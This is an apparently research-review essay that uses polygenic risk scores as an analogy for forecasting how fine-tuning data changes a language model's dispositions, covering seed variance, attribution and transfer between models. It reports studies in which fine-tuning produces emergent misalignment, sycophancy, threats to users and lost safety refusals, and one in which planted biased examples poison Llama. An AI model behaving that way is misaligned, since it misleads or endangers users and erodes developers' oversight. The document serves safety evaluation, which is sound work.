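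Margaret Pepe and colleagues examined this limitation of the odds ratio in 2004, and *Quantification of population benefit in evaluation of biomarkers* illustrates it with overlapping curves like these. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* shows that the problem also arises with yes-or-no markers, such as whether a person carries a particular variant. A marker that correctly identifies 80% of cases and has an odds ratio of 10 also mislabels 29% of healthy people as cases. That share is 73% with an odds ratio of 1.5 and still 7% with an odds ratio of 50.

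Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification*, applied the normal-curve conversion to 926 polygenic scores for 310 diseases. The median detection rate was 11% at a 5% false-positive rate. A detection rate of 80% would require an odds ratio of about 12 per standard deviation, but the median among the scores was 1.31.

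The choice of comparison can make a risk score look better, as it does for coronary artery disease. People in the top 1% of a typical polygenic score for the disease have about 13 times the odds of people in the bottom 1%, but this comparison leaves out 98% of the population, including most of the people who will get the disease. The same score has a detection rate of 12%. Among 50-year-olds, about 5% of whom develop the disease within ten years, it would produce about eight false positives for every true positive. Wald and Old (2019) had already disputed the larger claims for such scores in *The illusion of polygenic disease risk prediction*.

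### Equally good scores that disagree

Two scores can be equally accurate across a population and still give different results for the same person. Abramowitz, Boulier and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Performance and Agreement of Coronary Heart Disease Polygenic Risk Scores*, calculated 48 scores for 171,095 participants in an American research programme. They added each score to a model of who had the disease, and 46 performed equally well to within 0.02 in AUROC and Brier score. Yet 20% of participants were in the top 5% of risk on at least one score and in the bottom 5% on another. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if every score gave each person the same result, was 0.37.

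The 20% figure somewhat overstates the disagreement. With 46 scores, each person has many chances to land at both extremes, and two scores chosen at random would place the same person at opposite extremes much less often. The margin of 0.02 is also wide, because adding a polygenic score to a clinical risk model typically raises the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03, according to the review *Polygenic risk scores for cardiovascular disease*. Some of the 46 scores may therefore be considerably better than others.

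Still, weak predictors have a lot of room to disagree. If two scores each explain a share R² of a trait's variance, the correlation between them can be as low as

lowest possible correlation = 2R² − 1

Two scores that each explained 90% of the variance in an outcome would have a correlation of at least 0.8 with each other. If each explained 40%, the correlation could be as low as −0.2, and at 5% it could be as low as −0.9. Real polygenic scores agree more than these minimums because they draw on overlapping studies, but they don't use the same variants. *Assessing agreement between different polygenic risk scores in the UK Biobank* (Clifton, Collister and colleagues, 2022) compared an older and a newer score for each of three conditions, including breast cancer. The two scores for each condition had nearly the same AUROC, but at least 20% of the variants in each older score had no close equivalent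 in the newer one.

A single score also has a margin of error for each person, as Yi Ding and colleagues stressed in 2022, because its weights are estimates. The person in the three-variant example had a score of 0.4 centimetres, with two copies of one variant and one copy of another. If each weight has an independent standard error of 0.05 centimetres, then

standard error of the score = √((2 × 0.05)² + (1 × 0.05)²) = 0.11 centimetres

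With 10,000 variants, one copy of each and a standard error of 0.02 centimetres per weight, the standard error of a person's predicted height would be 2 centimetres. The range of plus or minus 10.6 centimetres for height already includes this error, because researchers measure R² using the estimated weights. The error matters separately when a clinic applies a cut-off, because someone just above it might have been below it with weights from a different sample of people. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of individual level uncertainty of lung cancer polygenic risk score*, studied how this error affects the sorting of people by lung cancer risk.

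### Sorting people into groups

Supporters of polygenic scores reply that a score can be useful without precisely forecasting each person's outcome, if it identifies groups at high risk. *Advances and Applications of Polygenic Scores for Coronary Artery Disease* (Patel and Khera, 2022) reports that newer scores identify up to 8% of the population with triple the normal risk, and that doctors could not find these people from family history or clinical risk factors alone. *High Polygenic Risk of CAD Is Similar to That of Diabetes* (Hammoura, Åkerlund and colleagues, 2026) found that people in the top 20% of a recent score had about the same risk of coronary artery disease as people with diabetes or a previous ischaemic stroke.

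Hingorani and colleagues also find differences between groups. Among 50-year-olds, they estimate that the ten-year odds of coronary artery disease are 1 to 41 in the lowest fifth of scores and 1 to 11 in the highest fifth. They object that most cases occur among the many people with near-average scores. The top 2.5% have much higher odds, at 1 to 7, but account for only 7% of cases.

The dispute is therefore largely about how to use the scores. Statins are cheap and safe, so Hingorani and colleagues would offer them to more people instead of selecting recipients more carefully. In one model of 100,000 people, adding polygenic scores to the usual risk factors raised the number of prevented heart attacks and strokes from 957 to 974. Hingorani's group accepts that selecting a high-risk minority may make sense when an intervention is expensive, scarce or harmful.

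The same reasoning applies to a developer's safety checks. The developer can run an automated test that takes little compute on every fine-tuned model, whatever the forecast for its dataset. Expert reviewers have limited time, so even a weak forecast can help the developer decide which datasets the reviewers should look at first.

### Screening training runs

Chen and colleagues' best forecaster, the regression on four signals, had an AUROC of 0.801 on test cases, 22% of which were failures. The conversion that geneticists use gives a rough idea of how it would perform as a screening test. The result is an illustration, because it assumes that the forecaster's scores for failures and for other cases are each normally distributed with equal spread.

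The AUROC compares one random score from each curve. The difference between two such scores has a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √2, so

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2)

An AUROC of 0.801 corresponds to *d* = 1.2, and the earlier formula gives a detection rate of 33% at a 5% false-positive rate. The first row of the table applies these rates to 100 cases, 22 of which are failures. The other rows show the results if the developer lowers the threshold to catch more failures.

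| Share of failures caught | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 7 | 15 | 4 |
| 80% | 18 | 4 | 28 |
| 95% | 21 | 1 | 53 |

At the strict threshold, an alarm is worth acting on, since 7 out of 11 are correct. The absence of an alarm is much less informative, because 15 of the 89 cases without one still fail, so it lowers the probability of failure only from 22% to 17%. *Clinical Application Polygenic Risk Scores* (2023), from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, similarly warns doctors that a low score does not rule out significant risk.

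Alarms also become less reliable when failures are rarer. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 cases are failures. At the same threshold, the forecaster would catch about 7 of them and raise 49 false alarms.

These numbers are uncertain even if the normal curves are a good approximation. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 across random test sets, which corresponds to detection rates from 19% to 57%. The approximation is also rough, because breadth, the signal with the largest weight, has one value per dataset and the test included only nine datasets, so the scores probably form clumps instead of smooth curves. The best prompted language model had an AUROC of 0.65, which under the same assumption corresponds to detecting 14% of failures, close to the 12% for a typical coronary artery disease score.

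A forecaster can be well calibrated and still say little about a single case. Good calibration means that, for example, about 30% of the cases given a 30% probability of failure turn out to be failures. The regression was well calibrated, with an average gap of about 5 percentage points between forecast and observed frequencies, compared with 11 to 12 points for prompted models. But calibration is measured over groups of cases, so forecasting 22% for every test case would be perfectly calibrated and still wouldn't help a developer choose between two datasets.

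### One example, one run or one response

A developer may want to predict the effect of one training example, the disposition of a model after one training run, or one response from the finished model. Published accuracy figures differ in which of these predictions they cover.

| Published figure | One case in the calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bae and colleagues: rank correlations from 0.01 to 0.99 | One removed image | Effect of one example on the loss |
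| Ilyas and Engstrom: score of 0.97 | One random subset of the training data | Combined effect of many removals on the loss |
| Bhalla and colleagues: R² of 0.9 | One group of features | Which features a training run strengthens most |
| Chen and colleagues: AUROC of 0.801 | One model, dataset and failure mode | Whether a disposition rises past a threshold after one run |
| Ye and colleagues: accuracy of 86% | One prediction about a dataset | Whether the named behaviour increases after training |

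Only the first row directly tests the effect of a single example. The correlation there was 0.01 when the researchers retrained from scratch, and it reached 0.99 only for the response function that influence functions approximate. MAGIC's estimates were good overall, scoring 0.97 because their sums put the subsets in nearly the right order. The error could still be large for the particular example that a developer is thinking of deleting.

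The last two rows concern a whole training run, but the answer in both is only whether a behaviour increased. A developer who correctly expects an increase in sycophancy still doesn't know whether it will be one percentage point or thirty. Runs on the same data also differ by chance, so a forecast based on the data can at best give the average over possible runs.

None of the figures describes a single response. Suppose a developer knows that a model will give misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions, as GPT-4o did after training on insecure code. The best guess about any one answer is that it will be aligned, and this guess will be wrong one time in five. For 1,000 independent answers, the developer can expect about 200 misaligned ones, with a 95% range of 175 to 225. The forecast is useful for a large set of answers for the same reason that a height score is useful for 100 people.

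Emergent misalignment varies from question to question, so knowing the question can improve a forecast for one response. For rare behaviours, a forecast of the total may be all a developer needs. If a model threatens users in one answer out of 10,000, nobody can say which conversations will contain a threat, but the developer of a service that gives a million answers should prepare for about 100 threats.

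### Test datasets that differ more than real candidates

The accuracy of a forecaster also depends on how much the test cases differ from each other. If its forecasts are right on average and its errors are unrelated to them, then

R² = (variance of the forecasts) / (variance of the forecasts + variance of the errors)

Suppose a forecaster predicts how many percentage points a dataset will add to a model's sycophancy rate, and its errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. If researchers test it on datasets ranging from accurate astronomy answers to blatant flattery, and its forecasts have a standard deviation of 6 points, then R² is 36/(36 + 9) = 0.8, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.89.

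A developer then uses the forecaster to choose between several versions of a customer-service dataset, for which the forecasts have a standard deviation of only 1 point. R² falls to 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, a correlation of 0.32. The forecaster's 95% error range is plus or minus 5.9 points in both settings, which is small compared with the differences between the researchers' datasets but large compared with those between the developer's. Similarly, a height score would explain much more than 40% of the variance in a study that recruited only very tall and very short people.

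The AUROC also depends on the test cases, because obvious failures are easier to separate from harmless cases than borderline failures are. Chen and colleagues repeated their test with the same forecaster after dropping the 13 failures in which the rate had risen by less than 2 percentage points, and the AUROC rose from 0.801 to 0.832.

Their benchmark includes both flawed and harmless datasets by design, so some of the contrasts are large. Even among questions about the same failure, the AUROC of 0.79 depends partly on easy comparisons, such as accurate health answers against deliberately poor code. The forecaster will probably be less accurate when a developer uses it to rank two filtered versions of the same conversations.

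The persona-vector experiments of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues show that a forecast for one case can be much weaker than the overall association. The projections distinguished mild errors from extreme ones, but they did not distinguish two datasets that made the same false claims in different ways, although one usually did more harm.

An error in percentage points is easier to apply to a new set of candidate datasets than a correlation or an AUROC, because it isn't measured relative to the spread of the test datasets. A developer who has results from earlier training runs can also test a forecaster directly on past datasets that are as similar to each other as the current candidates are.

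## The same data can give different models

Training twice on the same dataset, with the same base model and settings, usually produces two models that behave somewhat differently. This difference comes from chance in training and cannot be predicted from the dataset, which limits how closely any forecast from the data can match the result of a single run.

### Sources of randomness

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so it involves fewer random choices than training from scratch, but the seed still determines several. The software shuffles the dataset, which determines the order of the examples and which of them share a batch. With a low-rank adapter, it also fills part of the adapter with random numbers before the first step. Some recipes switch off random parts of the network at each step.

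Even with a fixed seed, two runs can differ because of numerical noise. Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and processors that work in parallel don't always add in the same order.

A difference in the last digit can matter because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step left. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which changing a single bit of the starting weights made two networks' predictions differ as much as changing every random choice did. Jordan reproduced this for image classifiers, although the result depended on the length of training. Earlier studies have conflicting results on whether starting weights or data order matters more.

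Identical twins also differ, because of their different experiences and chance in how their bodies develop. A genetic score can explain at most the heritable share of the variation in a trait. For education that share is about 40%, so even a perfect score would have a correlation of only √0.40 ≈ 0.63 with years of schooling.

### A ceiling for forecasts from data

The same argument gives a ceiling for forecasts from training data. Suppose a developer trains several times on each dataset in a collection, with a new seed each time. The result of run *r* on dataset *i* is

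disposition = *m*<sub>*i*</sub> + *e*<sub>*ir*</sub>

where *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is the average over all possible seeds and *e*<sub>*ir*</sub> is the deviation of this run from that average. Let *D* be the variance of *m* between datasets and *S* the variance of *e* between seeds. Averaging *K* runs on each dataset leaves *m* unchanged but divides the variance of the deviations by *K*, so

variance of the *K*-run means = *D* + *S*/*K*

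A forecast based only on the data is the same for every seed. It can't covary with the deviations, so its covariance with the *K*-run means is just its covariance with *m*. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, which here is the standard deviation of the forecast times √*D*. Dividing by the standard deviations of the forecast and of the *K*-run means gives

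correlation ≤ √(*D* / (*D* + *S*/*K*))

A forecast reaches this ceiling only if it follows *m* perfectly. For a single run, the square of the ceiling is *D*/(*D* + *S*), the share of variance due to data. This share is the counterpart of heritability.

Ilyas and Engstrom make the same point about squared errors. They split an attribution method's expected error into a part that a better method can reduce, which depends on how far the prediction is from the average over seeds, and an irreducible part, which is the variance between seeds.

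The table shows the ceiling when *D* = 1 and *S* = 3.

| Runs averaged | Highest possible correlation | Highest possible R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

If the disposition is a sycophancy rate in percentage points, these values give a standard deviation of 1 point between the datasets' averages and 1.7 points between runs on the same dataset. If the deviations follow a normal curve, a perfect forecast would be within 3.4 points of a single run's rate 95% of the time, and within 1 point of the mean of twelve runs equally often.

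### Results averaged over seeds

Researchers often repeat an experiment with several seeds and publish the mean. For example, most of the results in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) are means of three runs. This is a sensible way to find out whether a dataset tends to cause a behaviour. But a forecaster that predicts such means well may be much worse at predicting one run. With the values in the table, a forecaster that had a correlation of 0.80 with the means of twelve runs would have a correlation of only 0.45 with single runs:

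0.80 × √((*D* + *S*/12) / (*D* + *S*)) = 0.80 × √(1.25/4) = 0.45

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models on the same instructions with three seeds and measured their cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists study in people. Some biases were consistent across seeds, but others were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. The averages over seeds still correlated strongly with the biases of the fully fine-tuned model.

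The ceiling is sometimes high. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on four versions of a dataset designed to have different effects on its preference for one grammatical construction. With five seeds for each version, the effects went in the predicted direction every time. The published means and standard deviations imply that the data accounted for about 99% of the variance, which puts the ceiling for a single run above 0.99.

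That share is high partly because the researchers chose datasets with very different effects. The two most similar versions shifted the preference by −0.43 and −0.29 on average. If the comparison included only these two, the data would account for only about 80% of the variance, even though the effect of the seeds would be no larger.

### Attribution scores that change with the seed

The seed also affects which training examples seem responsible for a behaviour. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small classifiers on 1,000 images to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They changed only the starting weights and compared each image's influence scores across runs. For influence functions, the average correlation between two runs was 0.02. Influence functions are supposed to estimate the effect of removing an image and retraining, but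 measuring that effect directly gave a correlation of 0.04. All the classifiers were at least 95% accurate.

Other attribution methods were much more consistent. Scores based on the angle between gradients had a correlation of 0.96 across starting weights. But the most consistent methods were the worst at finding examples that the researchers had planted to corrupt the model, so consistency alone is not evidence that a score is right. Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommend averaging each score over several trained models. Averaging helped find the planted examples, though most methods still failed on one of two datasets.

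Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether the effect of removing one training image can be distinguished from chance. They trained ten networks with the image and ten without it, took five snapshots of each, and compared the losses on test images. If removing an image had no effect, the p-values should average about 0.5.

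For a small network trained on 500 photographs, the average was 0.69 when the starting weights varied and 0.49 when only the batches did. The effects were clearer with 150 handwritten digits, where the averages were 0.33 and 0.03. The test most like fine-tuning a language model used a low-rank adapter to fine-tune a vision transformer on the digits. Its average was 0.79 even though only the batches varied, compared with 0.37 for a conventional network with about as many trainable weights. In most experiments, a few pairs of training and test images showed a consistent effect, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs.

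*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) interprets this kind of result less pessimistically. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the range of possible models very slightly, so it takes many training runs to detect the change. An influence estimate can accurately predict that small change and still barely correlate with the results of single retraining runs.

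*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya et al., 2025) includes the randomness in its definition of influence. The definition is based on many hypothetical training runs, half with a particular example and half without it. The example is influential if someone who sees only the outcome of a run can tell whether the example was in the data. The score is the distance between the two groups of outcomes in standard deviations, so an effect scores high only if it is large compared with chance.

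Calculating this score directly would take hundreds of runs. The f-INE algorithm uses one, and substitutes gradients from many points during training for the results of separate runs. Panda and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B after adding 50 instructions with answers biased against Joe Biden to an ordinary fine-tuning dataset. More than 60% of the biased examples were in the top fifth of f-INE's ranking, compared with 44% for LESS. Over the whole dataset, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less between three seeds. This is an improvement, but finding planted examples is easier than predicting what a model would do after retraining without them.

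### How much dispositions vary

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much a safety-related disposition depends on the seed. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two general instruction datasets that contained no safety-related questions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then gave every model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled.

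Fine-tuning raised this share substantially in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on the Dolly dataset for four epochs (passes through the data) fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

Some of this gap comes from the test, because the models' outputs were partly random. Fraser and colleagues got different results when they tested the same model repeatedly. With 440 requests, this randomness gives a standard error of at most about 2 percentage points, so the results for five identical models could span 4 or 5 points. The seed probably explains much of the remaining difference, but the gaps were smaller in other settings.

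Weak side effects can disappear when a developer repeats the training. In their check of 540 datasets, Ye and colleagues retrained Qwen3-1.7B on data that had already raised a target behaviour once. Under their stricter rule, an increase counted only if the score was both above the base model's range and more than three standard deviations above the average of 40 models trained on random samples of ordinary data. Only 66% of the datasets passed again. Ye and colleagues compare this with the instability that Betley and colleagues saw in December 2025, in the study that included the old bird names.

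Yet the scores from the first and second runs had a correlation of 0.96. If the seed variance is the same for every dataset, the expected correlation between two single runs is *D*/(*D* + *S*), so 0.96 implies that forecasts of a single run can reach a correlation of at most 0.98 with its scores. The seed barely changed the overall ranking because the collection included both strong and weak effects. The collection also covered 18 behaviours, and differences between them probably explain some of the correlation.

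The datasets that failed the second time mostly had weak effects, with scores close to the threshold. Their median score in the first run was 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.103 for the datasets that passed again. A few answers can decide whether such a dataset passes. One dataset in the original collection counts as making the model threaten users because 3 of the model's 96 test answers contained at least a hint of a threat, and the selection rule requires at least three.

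Selection inflated the first scores somewhat. A dataset entered the collection only if its first run passed, so the collection contains more lucky first runs than unlucky ones. Geneticists call this the winner's curse. Variants that stand out in one study tend to have smaller effects in the next.

Other evidence suggests that differences between seeds can matter less than they seem to. Jordan trained 60,000 image classifiers that differed only in their seed, and their accuracy on the test set ranged over 1.4 percentage points. But when Jordan split the test images in half, the quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The networks made errors on different images, but they would have had almost the same accuracy over an unlimited supply of similar images. Two fine-tuned models could likewise be sycophantic on different prompts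 and still have nearly the same rate of sycophancy over a large enough set.

Jordan found two exceptions, and both can apply to fine-tuning. The seed made a real difference to accuracy when training was unstable, as in fine-tuning the language model BERT-Large, and when the test data was of a different kind from the training data. Emergent misalignment is an extreme example of the second, because the training data may be entirely code while the test questions are about other subjects.

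*Persuasion Index* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, as a classifier with ten seeds per dataset. On one dataset, accuracy averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.14 across seeds. On another, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.02, but the share of positive cases that the classifier found had a standard deviation of 0.26. A rate averaged over many kinds of prompt could hide similar differences between seeds in a chat model, if one seed makes it worse on medical questions and another on legal ones.

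### Predicting the range of outcomes

One response to this randomness is to forecast the range of possible results, since an average can hide differences that affect what a developer should do. Panda and colleagues give the example of two suspect data points. Removing one always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the other raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten. The average effect is the same, but a developer who will train only once is more likely to benefit from removing the first, and one who will train many times and keep the best model gains more from removing the second.

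Mlodozeniec and colleagues use an approach they call distributional attribution. They train several models on the full dataset with different seeds. For each model, they use influence functions or unrolled differentiation to estimate how its output would change if certain examples were missing from the training data. The shifted outputs approximate the range of results that retraining without those examples would give. In a test on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the distribution of shifted outputs was closer to the results of actual retraining than the original models' outputs were.

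In another small experiment, removing one example moved the average prediction more than removing any other did. Removing a different example moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A method that estimates only average effects would miss the second example's importance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found handwritten digits whose removal made training results more consistent. The researchers have not yet shown that this works for a large language model's dispositions.

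This kind of forecast would help a developer judge how risky a training run is. Suppose two datasets each raise a model's rate of misaligned answers by 2 percentage points on average, and the developer can accept a rise of at most 5 points. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.5 points for one dataset and 3 for the other, a run on the first will almost never exceed the limit, while a run on the second will exceed it about 16% of the time, though the developer can't know in advance which runs will.

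### Predicting one particular run

MAGIC avoids the ceiling by fixing every random choice in the run. *S* is then zero, so a perfect method could have a correlation of 1. This partly explains why MAGIC's scores were so high.

A prediction about one particular model is useful to someone investigating a model that already exists. A company whose assistant has become dishonest wants to know which data made that assistant dishonest, and cares less about other models the same data might have produced. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that people often want to know about individual models.

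The prediction is also useful for repairing the model, but only if the developer repeats the original run exactly, apart from the removed examples. MAGIC gives those examples a weight of zero and leaves all the others in their original batches. A developer who deletes the examples and lets the software reshuffle the rest is in effect using a new seed, so the prediction no longer applies exactly. Numerical noise can cause the same problem if the recipe is sensitive to tiny differences.

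If the developer plans to use a new seed, the average effect over many seeds is a better guide. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that repeating MAGIC with different seeds and averaging the results would estimate it, although each seed needs its own training run and calculation.

### Repeating runs and testing the released model

The comparison with genetics breaks down when it comes to measuring the ceiling. Geneticists estimate heritability by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins or other relatives, and have to make assumptions about how similar their environments were. A developer can train *K* times on each of several datasets and calculate both variances directly:

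*S* = average variance between runs on the same dataset

*D* = variance of the datasets' means − *S*/*K*

The subtraction removes the chance variation that remains in the means. Suppose a developer trains three times on each of 20 datasets. If the average variance between runs on the same dataset is 3 and the variance of the means is 2, then *S* is 3 and *D* is 2 − 3/3 = 1, the values in the earlier table. With these 60 runs, the standard error of *S* would be about 22% of its value. This *S* also includes random variation from sampling the models' answers, which the developer can reduce by sampling more answers from each model.

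Developers can also train on both datasets with the same seeds, which sometimes makes the comparison much more precise. In the GPT-2 experiment, the seed that produced the largest shift with one version of the data also produced the largest shift with the others. The difference in shift between the two most similar versions ranged from 0.12 to 0.15 when the seeds matched, but could have been anywhere from 0.03 to 0.25 with different seeds. Matching seeds may work less well for datasets that have little text in common, because the same seed then puts unrelated examples into corresponding batches.

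Repeating a large training run may cost too much, but the developer can measure the resulting model's dispositions as soon as training ends. These tests use the same model that the developer will release, so the results include any effect of the random seed. If the developer later corrects a few examples and trains again, the new model needs its own test.

A developer who can afford several runs may decide to release the best-behaved model. Jordan's results are a reason to check that choice on new prompts, because a model may come first on one set of prompts only by chance.

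## Transfer to other models and other populations

A developer who needs a forecast for a new model often has results only from older or smaller ones. Those results help only if the new model responds to training data in much the same way. Geneticists face a similar problem with polygenic scores, which predict less accurately in ancestry groups other than the one they were developed in.

### Accuracy across ancestries

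In 2019 about 79% of participants in genome-wide association studies had European ancestry, compared with 16% of the world's population. *Current clinical use of polygenic scores will risk exacerbating health disparities* (Martin, Kanai and colleagues, 2019) used the effects of genetic variants estimated in Europeans to calculate polygenic scores for 17 body measurements and blood test results in the UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people. Prediction accuracy (R²) was lower than in Europeans by a factor of 1.6 in Hispanic/Latino Americans, 1.7 in South Asians, 2.5 in East Asians and 4.9 in Africans.

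*Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) covered five traits and three diseases, and *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (2025) covered 52 traits. The table shows how much of the scores' accuracy in Europeans remained in other populations.

| Study | South Asian | East Asian | African |
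|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and colleagues | 59% | 40% | 20% |
| Wang, Guo and colleagues | 72% | 64% | 24% |
| *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy* | 51% | 37% | 24% |

Some of the variation comes from the choice of traits, since polygenic scores for behavioural and social traits transfer less well than scores for biological ones. Some comes from the method, since Wang, Guo and colleagues used only genetic variants that passed a strict significance test, and scores that include weaker variants tend to lose more accuracy.

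Prediction accuracy also falls in the other direction. When Martin and colleagues ran equally large association studies in Britain and Japan, genetic scores predicted traits better in people of the same ancestry as the study that supplied the effect estimates.

### Stand-ins, frequencies and effects

Most variants in a score are stand-ins for others. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to occur together (linkage disequilibrium). An association study often picks up a neighbour of the variant that actually affects the trait, and how strongly the two are correlated depends on a population's history. Wang, Guo and colleagues give the example of a stand-in whose squared correlation with the causal variant is 0.8 in the original population and 0.6 in another. It explains 25% less of the trait's variance in the second population (1 − 0.6/0.8), even if the causal variant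 has the same effect in both.

Frequencies differ too. If a version of a variant has frequency *p* and an effect of β per copy, then

variance it explains = 2*p*(1 − *p*)β²

A variant with effect size β contributes 0.5β² to a trait's variance at a frequency of 0.5, and 0.095β², about a fifth as much, at a frequency of 0.05. Association studies are best at finding variants that are common in the people they study, and those variants are on average less common elsewhere. Studies of Europeans also miss variants that are rare in Europe but common elsewhere.

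Finally, the causal variants themselves may have different effects. Wang, Guo and colleagues combine all these causes in an approximate formula:

share of accuracy that remains ≈ ρ² × (*h*₂² / *h*₁²) × (factor for linkage and frequency)

Here ρ is the correlation between the causal variants' effects in the two populations, and *h*₁² and *h*₂² are the trait's heritabilities in the original population and the new one. If ρ is 0.8 and nothing else differs, 64% of the accuracy remains.

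Differences in linkage and allele frequency between populations can greatly reduce a score's accuracy on their own. Wang, Guo and colleagues simulated traits with identical causal effects and heritability in every population, and scores still kept just 46% of their accuracy in Africans, 77% in East Asians and 91% in South Asians. For the real traits, they estimated that linkage and frequency explained about 86% of the loss in Africans, 57% in East Asians and 37% in South Asians. In the later study of 52 traits, the estimates were 82%, 34% and 25%. The estimates for Africans are similar, but in both studies much of the loss in Asian populations has other causes.

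Differences in genetic effects seem to be a minor cause, at least among people in the same country. *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes* (2025) compared how well scores work on stretches of DNA of African and of European origin in UK Biobank participants. For 47 of 53 traits, the estimated correlation between the effects was 0.98. This is weaker evidence about people in different countries, whose environments differ more. Martin and colleagues mention alcohol use disorder, whose rates depend partly on how easily people can get alcohol.

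### Individuals and groups within one ancestry

The accuracy of polygenic scores declines gradually with genetic distance, without a sharp drop at the edge of an ancestry group. In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) applied scores derived from British data to patients in Los Angeles and measured each patient's genetic distance from the people in the British data. Across 84 traits, distance and accuracy had an average correlation of −0.95. Even among patients of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the closest tenth.

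Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, compared predictions with the measured traits of 69,500 people and reached a very different result. Genetic distance explained only 0.51% of the variance in individuals' squared prediction errors for height. Across the 15 traits, a measure of socioeconomic deprivation explained between 0.02% and 0.53% of the variance, and for most traits it explained more than genetic distance did.

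The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure accuracy differently. Ding and colleagues used a theoretical estimate of how well a score captures a person's genetic predisposition, assuming that variants have the same effects in everyone. Wang, Lin and colleagues used actual errors, and one person's error is mostly chance. Suppose a trait has a variance of 1, and a score explains 40% of it in half of the population and 10% in the other half. The average squared errors are then 0.6 and 0.9. If errors follow a normal curve, squared errors vary so much within each half that the difference between the halves explains only about 2% of their total variance. A fourfold loss of accuracy would therefore barely show in individual errors. The comparison with deprivation is still informative, because chance obscures both factors equally.

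Wang, Lin and colleagues also found that some traits don't follow the usual pattern. The score for lymphocyte count, a measure of immune cells in the blood, lost nearly all its accuracy even at short genetic distances. When they re-estimated the variants' effects in a genetically similar group, 32% of the effects had the opposite sign, compared with 10% for triglycerides. They suspect that natural selection on the immune system changes these effects quickly. For type 2 diabetes, the trend depended on the measure of accuracy. The share of positive predictions that were correct stayed about the same at medium and large distances, while the share of cases that the score detected generally rose.

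The accuracy of polygenic scores can also vary among people of similar ancestry. Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues (2020) tested scores in British people with very similar ancestry in *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*. A score for diastolic blood pressure was 1.15 times as accurate for women as for men when the study used to build it included both equally, and 1.35 times as accurate when that study included only women. A score for body mass index was 1.4 times as accurate in the youngest quarter as in the oldest. A score for years of schooling was twice as accurate in the most deprived quarter as in the least deprived, a difference about as large as the average difference between Europeans and East Asians.

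Mostafavi and colleagues found that variants' effects correlated almost perfectly between these groups but were larger in the groups where prediction worked better. A score could therefore rank variants correctly in every group and still get the size of their effects wrong.

### Which causes recur in models

Suppose a researcher estimates how much each example in a dataset contributes to misalignment in one model, and a developer uses these scores to clean the same dataset before training another model. The evidence so far suggests that such scores don't transfer well between models. Genetics gives some reason to expect better. There, the two best-understood causes of poor transfer between populations are differences in how often variants occur and in which variants occur together. Neither cause applies here, because the scores are used on the same dataset they were estimated from. Only the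 effects of the examples can differ between the models, and the effects of genetic variants often differ little between human populations.

The best test comes from *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* by Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) at the research group EleutherAI. They trained models on datasets of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers and education, using 5,900 examples from each. In most experiments, they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B with low-rank adapters for a single pass through the data. They then asked each model 44 questions, ten times each, and had another model rate the answers for alignment from 0 to 9, counting scores below 3 as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of OLMo's answers were aligned.

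### Unequal examples in one model

Paulo and colleagues estimated each training example's influence with EK-FAC and with gradient similarity. They measured the disposition using sampled answers instead of the usual substitute, the loss on a few fixed answers. For each question, they sampled ten answers from the misaligned model and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its alignment rating was above or below the question's average. Misaligned and aligned answers therefore contributed with opposite signs, and features common to both, such as being in English, largely cancelled out.

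They then removed 20% of the career advice in different ways and retrained. They ran each experiment twelve times, combining four starting points for the adapter with three orders of the data.

| Examples removed (20%) | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
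| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

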